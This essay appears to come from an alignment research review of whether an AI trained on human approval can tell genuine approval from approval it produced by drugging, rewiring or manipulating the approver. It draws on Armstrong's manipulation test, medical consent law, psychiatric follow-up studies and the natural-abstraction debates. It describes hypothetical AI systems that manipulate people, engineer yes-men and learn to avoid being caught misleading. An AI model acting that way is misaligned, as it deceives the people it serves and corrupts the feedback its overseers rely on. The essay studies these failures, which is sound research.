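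A hundred small adjustments, each acceptable to the person the previous one produced, could turn Hugh into somebody he would originally have been horrified to become. Refusals made in advance cause the opposite problem. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that and order her a burger. A strict version of agreed change would ignore the second request, since it comes from a change of heart she had tried to rule out. But many people would say she is entitled to the burger if she has simply changed her mind.

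### Fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong tried to avoid these questions about valid agreement by looking for signs of manipulation in the system's behaviour. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* starts from a crude version of "satisfy human preferences", in which the system maximises whatever goal the human agrees to. If the system can influence the human, it will steer them towards the goal on which it can score highest. Making someone devoted to one particular goal presumably takes a lot of directed optimisation, so Armstrong proposed looking for signs of that optimisation.

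Armstrong's test for manipulation is whether the human's final values depend sensitively on the details of the system's own objective. Effort would be a poor test, since teaching someone calculus takes months and spiking a drink takes seconds. Suppose the system can score at most 10 if Hugh wants a garden and at most 8 if he wants a boat, so it makes him want a garden. If all the boat scores are doubled, their maximum becomes 16, and the system makes him want a boat instead. An arbitrary choice of scale has then decided what Hugh cares about, which is a good sign that the system is manipulating him. If the system couldn't influence his wishes, the doubling would change nothing, because the system would still be serving the goal he already had.

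The test catches the making of what Armstrong calls engineered fanatics, but it fails for yes-men. A yes-man agrees to whatever the system suggests, so he is useful whether or not the boat scores are doubled, and a system with almost any version of the objective would produce the same one. Because his final values don't depend sensitively on the objective, the test does not flag him. Armstrong concluded that the idea fails here. The drug that makes Hugh say yes to everything produces a yes-man, so the test misses the case that makes learned approval dangerous.

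### What Hugh would have said without the system

The same note mentions another remedy, which is to define human preferences counterfactually, as what they would have been if the system had not interfered. Armstrong adds that it isn't fully clear how to define such preferences. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, later made part of the idea precise. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's goal depends only on facts about the world that it can discover but not change:

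P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history), summed over possible worlds

The agent's experience serves only as evidence about which world it is in. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that would have been written had nobody turned the agent on, forging a note doesn't help, because the forgery carries no information about what would have been written.

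They also tested the difference in a small grid where an agent, playing a child, can ask its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the banker's money is worth 10 if banking is the right career, reaching the doctor's stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is, and each move costs 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent learned not to ask, because until it asked, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, which gave going straight for the money an expected score of 4.9. By the correct standard, it scored −0.1. The counterfactual agent pursued whichever career the mother would name if it followed a fixed route to her, so it fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

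The counterfactual works in the grid because the programmers specified the route and the mother gives one of two answers. Hugh's approval is harder to define this way, because if nobody had switched the system on, nobody would have asked him about its plans. The definition must therefore also specify who explains the plans to him and how. The counterfactual removes only the system's own influence, so the partner's rewiring stays in place. It also removes the system's good influence, including the antidepressant it supplied and its accurate argument about the house.

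Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that an uninfluenceable learning process has to be worked out rigorously in advance, because if people can modify it while it runs, the agent can almost certainly push it in a direction it prefers. Even "asking a parent" would need definitions of "asking" and "parent".

### Whether "altered" has a neutral definition

Carroll and colleagues give a definition of "altered" that doesn't presuppose which influences are legitimate. An agent influences a person if the probabilities of that person's future states of mind differ from what they would have been had the agent done nothing. This is far too broad to be grounds for disqualifying someone's approval, since even a successful lesson changes the pupil. When they required an agent to avoid all influence in this sense, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

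Even asking for approval can fail this standard. Soares points out that any question a system asks its operator will affect the operator in some way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes such effects that psychologists have measured. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. Choosing can also change how much people value the options, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. Hugh may therefore have no settled verdict for the system to leave undisturbed.

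Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is unavoidable and propose to limit it. One of their constraints is that the person, looking back from the end, must endorse the whole course of events, with dissatisfaction below a set tolerance. A thoroughly rewired Hugh would easily pass that check, so they also want limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. Somebody still has to set those limits, and the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is wrong, since a good school changes a child more than a sedative changes an adult.

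Defining alteration by how the change is made works better. Teaching changes the connections between nerve cells through things the pupil hears, understands and can dispute, whereas a drug or an electrode changes the brain without going through any of these steps. Whether a change counts as alteration is then mostly a question of fact, and the definition separates teaching from covert drugging. But it also counts taking an antidepressant as alteration, and it doesn't count months of isolation and propaganda. So an approver's having been altered in this sense is a reason to examine their approval more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the approval counts.

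A pair of examples from Carroll and colleagues shows why a purely formal definition can't settle the question either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates leaving her alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she is exercising, she rates leaving her alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she would want to be nudged even at times when she is tired. Bob's case has the same ratings and the same transitions, so any rule that uses only those must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob.

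One objection is that the model leaves out too much, including that one system spreads falsehoods and the other suggests a workout, and that a fuller description would tell them apart. Carroll and colleagues concede that their result partly relies on an incomplete description, though they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant in practice. The objection is right that a fuller model could include whether the system acted in secret, whether it told the truth, and whether the person could stop or undo the change. But somebody would still have to decide how much each of these matters, and researchers have not agreed on that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they dispute both how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence. A system can observe that Hugh's brain has changed and how, but the weight it gives to secrecy,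 deception or irreversibility has to come from people's judgements about such cases.

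## How people judge approval given by an altered mind

People often have to make decisions while ill, drunk or heavily medicated, so doctors and courts regularly decide whether consent given in an altered state counts. If their judgements agreed, a system could learn them as it learns other facts about people. Doctors and courts do agree when a person is too drugged to think, but they agree much less when the person thinks clearly and their preferences depend on what somebody has done to their brain.

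### The test for capacity

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test for whether a person can make a decision about, for example, their own medical treatment. The law presumes that adults can. When somebody has reason to doubt it, an assessor works through two stages, which Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, describe. The first concerns the person's ability to make this particular decision. Under the Act's third section, *Inability to make decisions*, people lack this ability if they cannot do any one of the following:

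- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision

The second stage applies only to people who fail the first. The assessor must be satisfied that an impairment in the working of the mind or brain caused the failure, though the impairment need not be a diagnosed illness.

The test therefore concerns how a person decides as well as what they say. A patient who answers "yes, go ahead" but can't hold the risks in mind long enough to consider them lacks capacity for that decision, while one who weighs the risks and makes a choice the doctor considers foolish has it. The same person may be able to agree to a blood test but not to choose between two complicated operations.

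Official guidance on the Act lists intoxication among the things that can affect capacity, along with dementia, psychosis and severe stress. But someone who has had two glasses of wine and can still do all four things keeps the right to decide. A person too drunk to weigh the risks of an operation can't make that decision then, but may be able to the next day. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* points out that a lack of capacity can be temporary.

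Drugs and implants can also give people the capacity to make decisions. Opioids may leave one patient too confused to decide but relieve another's pain enough for them to think. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, a woman whose epileptic seizures stop her from retaining and weighing information unless her brain stimulator is on. A rule that counted approval only from unaltered brains would wrongly exclude any she gave with the stimulator on, as it would exclude approval from the patient on antidepressants.

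Hugh would probably fail the test on the drug that makes him say yes to everything, because he would hear about the risks without giving them any weight. He is harder to assess if his business partner has secretly rewired him instead. He can then explain the transfer of his savings, remember the sum, and weigh the loss against the pleasure of helping a man he adores. An assessor who knew about the rewiring might argue that the adoration prevents him from weighing anything properly, but one who didn't know would have little reason to doubt him. A court could still set the transfer aside on grounds such as fraud or undue influence, which depend on how the partner got his approval.

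### Approval after the fact

In 1975, the psychiatrist Alan Stone described the "thank you theory", a justification for treating patients who refuse treatment. Under this theory, a doctor may override a refusal if the patient lacks the capacity to refuse and the treatment is likely to help, because the patient would thank the doctor after recovering. This resembles the reading of approval as later judgement, except that the later judgement counts only when the patient lacked the capacity to make the earlier one.

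Several research teams have asked patients afterwards what they think. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 voluntary and involuntary patients within two days of admission to two American hospitals and reached 270 of them again some weeks after discharge. Later studies in Europe concentrated on involuntary patients or on patients who had lacked capacity. The figures below are percentages of the patients who answered the question.

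| Patients | Interviewed again | When | Later said that the admission or treatment decisions had been needed or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, said at admission that they did not need hospital | 270 of 433 (whole sample) | Weeks after discharge | 52% (33 of 64) |
| 11 European countries, involuntary | 1,809 of 2,326 | 1 month after admission | 55% |
| The same patients | 1,613 of 2,326 | 3 months after admission | 63% |
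| 22 English hospitals, involuntary | 396 of 778 | 1 year after admission | 40% |
| London, lacked capacity at admission and regained it | 94 of 115 (both London groups) | About 1 month after admission | 83% (29 of 35) |
| London, lacked capacity and did not regain it | As above | About 1 month after admission | 41% (20 of 49) |

The studies worded the question differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Only half of the eligible patients in the European and English studies took part at all, and the English figure of 40% comes from about a quarter of them. The English researchers thought the figure might have been even lower if they had reached everybody.

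Even so, a large minority of involuntary patients do not come to approve, and in England most did not. Three months after admission, approval ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and differences between countries remained after the researchers allowed for diagnosis, symptoms and social circumstances. The data don't show why. But if local practice affects whether patients later approve, their approval is partly a judgment of how staff treated them.

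The London study is the most useful for Stone's theory because it checked whether patients had regained capacity before asking for their views. Those who had were about twice as likely as the others to endorse the decisions made for them. That supports giving their opinion more weight than that of patients who still lacked capacity. However, the capacity assessment included whether patients appreciated that they were ill, and patients who accept this are already more likely to agree with the doctor. The group who regained capacity was also small, and some may have hoped that a grateful answer would get them home sooner.

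Patients can come to believe that treatment was necessary without being grateful for it. In the American study, patients' accounts of how much others had coerced them hardly changed between the interviews, and neither did their feelings about the admission. Among patients who had been committed against their will and had at first said they didn't need hospital, 61% still said so later. Gardner and colleagues didn't think treatment had simply cheered people up and made them more agreeable, because a better mood should have made all the answers more favourable, and only the answer about needing hospital had shifted.

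They quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who held that later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal but can show that the doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight. Later approval is then evidence, and its value depends on whether the patient could have withheld it. Many of these patients did withhold it. If Hugh's system rewires him to approve of everything it does, he will thank it whether or not the rewiring was good for him, so his thanks are no evidence either way.

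### One patient, two settings

Deep brain stimulation sends a current through electrodes in the brain, which doctors can adjust or turn off. Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received a stimulator for severe Parkinson's disease three years earlier. It had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms left him bedridden. They could find no setting that controlled these symptoms without making him manic.

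He could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, lucid but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, because they considered him competent only in that state. He chose the stimulation, and they arranged for his legal commitment to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

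The doctors' procedure matches the reading of approval as agreed change, since the man had capacity when he authorised a state in which he would lose it. What he said while manic did not decide the matter. But his unstimulated state wasn't neutral either, because he couldn't leave his bed, and that might have made him willing to accept almost anything in order to move. The doctors gave that state priority because he could reason in it, a justification that holds even if it wasn't the truer version of him.

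Reasoning ability can't settle the question when a patient has capacity in both states. Meier and D'Sa invent a patient called Ruth, whose stimulator treats her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She also has bowel cancer. With the device on, she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation to remove it. She understands and weighs the information in both states. Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways for her surgeons to proceed:

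- Follow the choice she makes in her usual state. She will probably live with the result in that state, unless a later change in her illness requires different settings.
- Follow her latest choice. This gives her the most time to reflect and matches current law, but it may depend on how the device happens to be set that day.
- Follow her earliest choice. This would need a new legal mechanism and gives her the least time to think.
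- Record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. This is the most thorough method, but if she still disagrees with herself, there is no third Ruth to settle it.
- Redesign the treatments until she picks the same one in both states. Medicine may not allow this, and it could leave her with little real choice.

Meier and D'Sa do not say which of Ruth's choices should prevail. They would first have to decide which preferences are authentic, and philosophers have many rival accounts of authenticity, including some that deny there is an authentic self at all. They reject always trusting the choice made without stimulation, because a device that someone has lived with for years may have become part of who they are. Asking Ruth which choice is really hers may not help, since patients often can't separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning.

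### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

Ruth's surgeons can switch the device and ask her again, but doctors can't reverse dementia to do the same. The best-known philosophical dispute about a changed person's wishes concerns dementia. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy to a medical student who visited her. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin supposes that before her illness she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

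Dworkin argues that the document binds Margo's doctors. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a meal, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. When Margo signed, she exercised her right to shape her life according to her critical interests. She can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her present enjoyment isn't a new decision that replaces the old one. Dworkin reasons the same way about a Jehovah's Witness who refused blood transfusions while competent, but later becomes deranged and begs for one. If the man would recover and be appalled to learn that he had received blood, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy.

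The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors should treat Margo. People who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them, and once they are ill they can't correct a mistake. Many people don't plan their lives as a coherent whole, so Dworkin may be giving everyone's earlier wishes an importance that only some people would claim. Dresser also doubts that the earlier woman has authority over the later one if little psychological connection remains between them. And society has reason to protect Margo because she is a conscious person enjoying her life.

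Dworkin and Dresser disagree about what happens to a person's authority when that person can no longer judge their life as a whole. Dworkin holds that the earlier person keeps it, while Dresser holds that it weakens and the present person's welfare takes precedence. Dresser values Margo's contentment because it shows that her life is going well for her, but neither of them treats it as equivalent to a competent patient's consent.

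Dworkin would presumably let Hugh's earlier refusal override anything Hugh says in a drugged stupor. But his argument relies on the later person's incapacity, and he accepted that a competent person may change their mind. If the rewired Hugh can still reflect on his life as a whole and endorses the result, the argument no longer gives the earlier Hugh clear priority. To restore that priority, the argument would need to add that a change of mind doesn't count if another person engineered it.

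### What ordinary people count as consent

Most philosophers and medical ethicists hold that consent is valid only if it is autonomous. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested whether ordinary people agree, and whether they care about a person's ability to decide well or about whether the person uses it. In three experiments, American online participants read about a character who says yes. The character either thinks the decision through, is able to but doesn't, or is unable to. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character had consented.

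| What the character agrees to | Participants kept after checks | Thinks it through | Able to, but doesn't | Unable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or a police search | 364 of 450 | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with a specific flaw such as impulsiveness or superstition | 384 of 600 | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Sale of a bracelet | 153 of 303 | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

Participants consistently gave lower ratings to people who were unable to decide. Carelessness made little difference in the first two experiments, even when participants read that surgery was the wrong choice for the patient. It lowered the rating in the third, possibly because some participants doubted that a woman recovering in hospital was as lucid as described.

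The bracelet experiment is the closest to Hugh's case. Sam visits Jessica in hospital and asks to sell a bracelet that she treasures. In one version, she is on powerful medication that leaves her unable to think the request through, and she says yes. Sam sells the bracelet to Melanie, who knows nothing about this. In this version, 21% of participants said that the bracelet now belonged to Melanie, compared with 57% when Jessica was lucid but careless and 81% when she was lucid and careful. Most participants therefore rejected the consent Jessica gave under medication, even though this meant that an innocent buyer would lose the bracelet.

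This result is less certain than it sounds. The checks removed half of the participants, and in the first two experiments even characters who were unable to decide scored above the midpoint of 4. Jessica's yes may have fared much worse because she was a capable adult on a strong drug, while those characters generally lacked ability. The stories also differ in other ways, including Sam's greed, so the comparison can't isolate the drug's effect.

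Nobody gave Jessica the medication to make her agree, and the experiments deliberately set aside interference by other people. The nearest form of interference with comparable evidence is deception. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers described people who agreed only because somebody had lied to them about something important, such as a seller about a product or a sexual partner about having HIV. Participants tended to call these interactions consensual, contrary to the dominant view among philosophers. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that this may be because a deceived person can still reason. If ordinary people do judge consent by the ability to reason, they might also accept a yes from the rewired Hugh, who reasons as well as ever, but none of these experiments included such a case.

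People can accept that somebody consented and still think it wrong to act on that consent. On average, participants rated Jessica's consent as valid even when she was careless, but they thought Sam behaved much worse in that case than when she was careful. So a set of human judgments about whether people consented would not show when the same judges think it was wrong to act on the consent.

A related question is whether people would want a life that somebody else had made pleasant by acting on their brain. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most readers to refuse to plug in, which would show that they care about more than how their lives feel.

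In an experiment published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could either stay or return to their real lives. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. So did 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 87% of those told they were really prisoners. If people cared above all about contact with reality, far more of them should have left. De Brigard attributed the results to a preference for the life people are used to.

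The result concerns what students said they would want for themselves, and a preference for the familiar is only one possible explanation. But it suggests that the same person could refuse an alteration beforehand and refuse to reverse it afterwards. Hugh is like Nozick's reader outside the machine until he is rewired, when he becomes like De Brigard's student inside it. Asking him at both times would produce two sincere answers without settling which to follow.

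### Where the judgements converge

The law, medical ethics and most participants in the bracelet experiment reject consent from a normally capable adult when a drug has left them unable to weigh what they are agreeing to. A system that learned human judgements well should therefore reject any approval Hugh gives while the drug has disabled his judgement. It should also learn that altering the brain doesn't by itself invalidate consent, since doctors routinely accept decisions from people who take antidepressants or painkillers or have brain stimulators.

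People have no such settled answer for somebody who reasons well in an altered state but wants something different from what they wanted before. Doctors can usually avoid the hardest version of this problem because their patients mostly agreed to the treatment, and the change in their preferences was a side effect. Neither is true when a system secretly rewires Hugh to obtain his approval. Almost everybody would condemn the rewiring, but they could still disagree about whether the decisions Hugh makes for the rest of his life are his own. There are few precedents, because nobody has yet been able to rewire a person so precisely.

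## Whether approval is a concept that any capable learner would extend correctly

People's judgements don't settle whether a rewired person's approval counts, so a system that learned those judgements perfectly would still lack an answer. But the answer might not depend on people's judgements. What temperature is doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and physicists on another planet would probably discover it too. If approval is like that, any capable enough learner might form the same concept and apply it the same way to cases nobody has labelled.

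The general idea behind this hope is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has done much to develop. According to the hypothesis, very different learners will arrive at many of the same summaries of the world, called natural abstractions, because the structure of the world makes those summaries useful.

There is some everyday evidence that different learners arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. So few examples can't rule out every other possible meaning, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they hear the word. Researchers have also found features that people can interpret inside neural networks, and similar internal representations in different networks. This is good evidence that learners often converge, but it doesn't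 show that they converge on the concept of approval.

### When two learners must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee a shared concept. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and that Alice's model explains them with a latent variable Λ. Bob may use a completely different one. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers. Two conditions matter:

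- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas that has become equally warm throughout. Measuring either of two well-separated portions of the gas gives the temperature, and once it is known, the motion of the molecules in one portion gives almost no information about their motion in the other.

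The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they agree on how to divide the world into those two observations, and that each one's latent variable satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain anything that can be recovered from each of them alone. Alice's variable can be, so Bob's must contain it. In the reverse direction, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her variable must be recoverable from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

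The theorem also allows for small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The second batch nearly always reveals the result of the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

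The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents. A system could therefore have all the information needed to express "what Hugh wants" without its developers knowing where that information is or whether their labels had identified it.

### Hugh's wants on Monday and Tuesday

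Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss approval, so what follows is an original application of their conditions and not an established result.

On an ordinary day, "what Hugh wants" is close to a natural latent. An observer can infer it from his words, his expression, his later choices or his memory of what he wanted. Once the observer knows it, Hugh's words add little information about his choices. Neither condition holds exactly, because Hugh is sometimes polite about plans he dislikes, and tiredness can affect both what he says and what he does.

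Naturalness helps somewhat with the drug that makes the approver say yes to everything. Because he would say yes to anything, his yes no longer gives any information about what he will choose or remember. A learner that tracks what all the signs of approval have in common therefore has a reason to ignore his yes. This counts against reading approval as "the approver says yes", which the ten thousand ordinary examples could not rule out.

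Thorough rewiring is harder. Suppose an observer thinks Hugh equally likely to want a garden or a boat. On Monday, either his words or his choices are enough to show which he wants. That night, the system tosses a coin to decide which he will want from now on, and rewires him to match, including his memories. On Tuesday, his words, expression, choices and memories are all consistent with one another again. The table shows how much uncertainty one observation leaves about each want.

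| | After hearing Hugh on Monday | After hearing Hugh on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| What he wanted on Monday | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| What he wants on Tuesday | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Each want is a natural latent for its own day but not for both days. The two together would explain everything Hugh says and does, but no single observation reveals both. A capable learner should therefore be able to express "what Hugh wanted on Monday" and "what Hugh wants on Tuesday" equally well. "What this person wants" may be as natural a concept as temperature, but neither its naturalness nor ordinary approval labels indicate which moment's wants the developers meant.

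One could object that lasting wants are more natural than momentary ones. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which one part of the state almost certainly stays the same over a long period while the rest gets scrambled. The lasting part is approximately a natural latent between the system's starting and ending states. Hugh's moods change by the hour, but he has wanted a garden for twenty years, so a learner might treat his rewired wants on Tuesday as an aberration.

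Most people would want that verdict on Tuesday. But if the rewired Hugh keeps wanting a boat for forty years, the same reasoning makes his wish for the garden the aberration. That reasoning also can't distinguish the rewiring from a change of heart after reading a book. The result depends on which period of his life the observations come from, and the theorem takes that choice as given.

The assumption that the learners make the same predictions is also doubtful here. Two systems could agree about everything people ordinarily do but disagree about how people would behave after an operation nobody has ever performed. Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options that people could not have dreamed of, and many of them would raise this problem. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, makes a related criticism in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting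 AGI desires* (2025). He argues that judging a new technology means judging the world in which people already use it, and that the natural abstractions of that world may differ from today's. If rewiring were routine, people might well use several words for what English speakers now call approval.

An imperfect concept of approval may still be good enough. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, following instructions safely depends mostly on motivations to reject options for going rogue, which leave more room for error than pursuing a long-term goal would. To refuse to rewire Hugh, a system only needs to recognise the rewiring as something to reject. It doesn't have to decide whose wants would count afterwards, unless somebody else has already rewired him.

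### Wentworth's hope and Yudkowsky's reply

Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment by Default* proposed a way for labels to pick out the right concept. As *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes it, a learner could model either what people value or the process that produced the labels. The second model fits the labels better but is more complicated. Adding noise, or discouraging overfitting in some other way, might lead the learner to choose the first.

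Byrnes doubts that the intended concept is always the simpler one. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, so neither is obviously simpler. He expects a system to learn the second first, because people's annoyance follows directly from catching someone misleading them. If so, noise and early stopping would not help, since the system would have the wrong concept from the beginning.

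Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different doubt in an exchange with Wentworth in 2024. He would not be surprised to find the concept of an electron inside an AI, because electrons exist no matter who studies them. He expected less overlap between human and AI concepts related to action, and the least between reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example was "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand. An AI that has nothing like effort might not have the category at all. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective, as well as corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

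Wentworth agreed that an AI probably wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do. But it might still need the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict humans, and developers could perhaps use that concept even if the AI didn't care about it. Another participant compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. Likewise, an AI that predicts what people say about their values should benefit from a good model of what they are struggling to express.

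This is a strong reply to the claim that an AI would have no concept of what Hugh wants, because a system that couldn't represent his wants would predict him badly. But the system has to predict Hugh on both Monday and Tuesday, so it needs to represent his wants on both days, and predicting him well gives it no reason to favour Monday's.

Wentworth's optimism is also conditional. He doesn't expect current training methods to reliably point an AI at whatever concept its builders choose, and he places most of his hope in other ways of setting its target. He imagines first using a strong AI for science and engineering, where it would seldom have to decide what counts as approval.

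### One heir or several

Armstrong doesn't think human values have a true essence for an AI to discover. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he argues that people can still extend many of their values to new situations in fairly decent ways. For example, he thinks "all men are created equal" leads fairly directly to votes for women, though it wasn't written for that purpose.

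Some concepts have only one plausible successor when people's understanding of the world changes. Armstrong's example is mass, which changed with relativity but remained recognisably the same idea. Other concepts have several, such as the everyday idea behind "It feels hot today", which led to both the physicist's definition of temperature and the neuroscientist's account of how people feel heat. Even temperature, the standard example of a natural abstraction, is therefore only one of the everyday idea's successors.

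Approval also seems to split into several concepts, including present judgement, judgement on reflection and agreed change. Asking which is the true one may be like asking whether heat is really the motion of molecules or the feeling on the skin. But people can keep both concepts of heat, whereas a system deciding whether to act on the rewired Hugh's yes has to give one answer.

Armstrong is fairly hopeful that a system can learn roughly the right concept from examples. Suppose a system earns reward when shown videos of happy people. The best-fitting hypothesis is that the reward is for the videos themselves. He believes the next strongest candidate will be something close to real human happiness, which fits the videos far more easily than share prices or the moons of Jupiter do. Developers could then rule out the first hypothesis and get roughly what they wanted. He says that he hasn't proved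 this, and he limits it to cases where the world doesn't change too much. That limit matters here because gaining the ability to rewrite an approver's brain is a large change.

### Fuzzy bundles

Byrnes is more pessimistic than Armstrong about how a machine would extend such concepts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes concepts like helpfulness and human flourishing as "a fuzzy bundle of associations", which shift as the learner finds out more about the world. An unfamiliar action, such as persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, may fit some of the associations very well and others badly. A person would keep thinking about it and consulting their own moral and social reactions until they came to a view. An AI without those reactions might form a preference almost at random, reject every option, or replace the old concept with new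 ones it doesn't care about.

He also thinks people overestimate how well these concepts extend. "Flourishing" is close to a synonym for "good". When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they judge by how they feel about it, then present their answer as though it followed from the meaning of the word. "Real approval" probably works similarly. Someone who hears about Hugh's rewiring feels that it is wrong, concludes that his yes can't be real approval, and may think any intelligent being would reach the same conclusion from the concept alone.

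One objection is that language models answer questions about rewiring or drugging the approver sensibly. Byrnes replies that these cases aren't new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. People have already written about brainwashing, so Byrnes's worry applies more to alterations that nobody has described. He concedes that he has no crisp argument for expecting blatant failures.

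### Whether manipulation has a precise definition

A learner with a natural concept of manipulation might avoid the question of which moment counts, since it could ignore any wants that manipulation had produced. Byrnes argues against this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), doubting that manipulation has what Wentworth calls a "True Name", a precise definition that would hold up however hard a system optimised for it.

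Byrnes starts from how people think about free will, which they tend to treat as a cause with no causes of its own. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the press to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. But Ahmed's own wants also have causes, such as his upbringing and whether he has had lunch. A system that predicts people better will model more of these causes, so it may have less basis for distinguishing Ahmed's own choices from other people's influence. People also judge influence partly by whether they like it, so one person may call a conversation "counsel" while another calls the same conversation "manipulation".

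Wentworth counters that any general intelligence must already contain something like a rule against manipulation, because solving a hard problem means splitting it into parts, and the processes working on different parts must not overwrite one another's goals. Byrnes doubts that minds contain such separate processes. In his example, a person drying a wool sweater before going out doesn't shrink it on high heat, because the wider aim of looking nice stays at the back of their mind. Wentworth replies that people often do lose sight of the wider aim. He admits that his argument is frustrating because it suggests a convergent concept exists without describing it.

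Even if Wentworth is right, the concept may not transfer to Hugh. Inside a problem-solver, each process gets its goal from the larger task, so overwriting that goal is clearly a mistake. Nobody assigned Hugh his goals, and he expects some of them to change through experience, argument and advice. It is hard to say which of those changes are legitimate, and that question doesn't arise for the processes.

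Byrnes's argument shows that the everyday idea of manipulation is confused, but part of the idea may still be useful. Doctors make workable decisions about capacity without settling what free will is, and covert brain surgery is an easier case than most of theirs. Byrnes also notes that people who become skilled at changing what others want seldom call it manipulation, preferring words like "inspiration" or "leadership". He worries that an AI with other goals might stretch its own concept in the same way.

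### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Critics say that people with these worries underestimate what intelligence involves. In 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that such a machine might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls these scenarios incoherent because they require a machine that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable yet believes benevolence might mean violently forcing people into something they don't want. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars.

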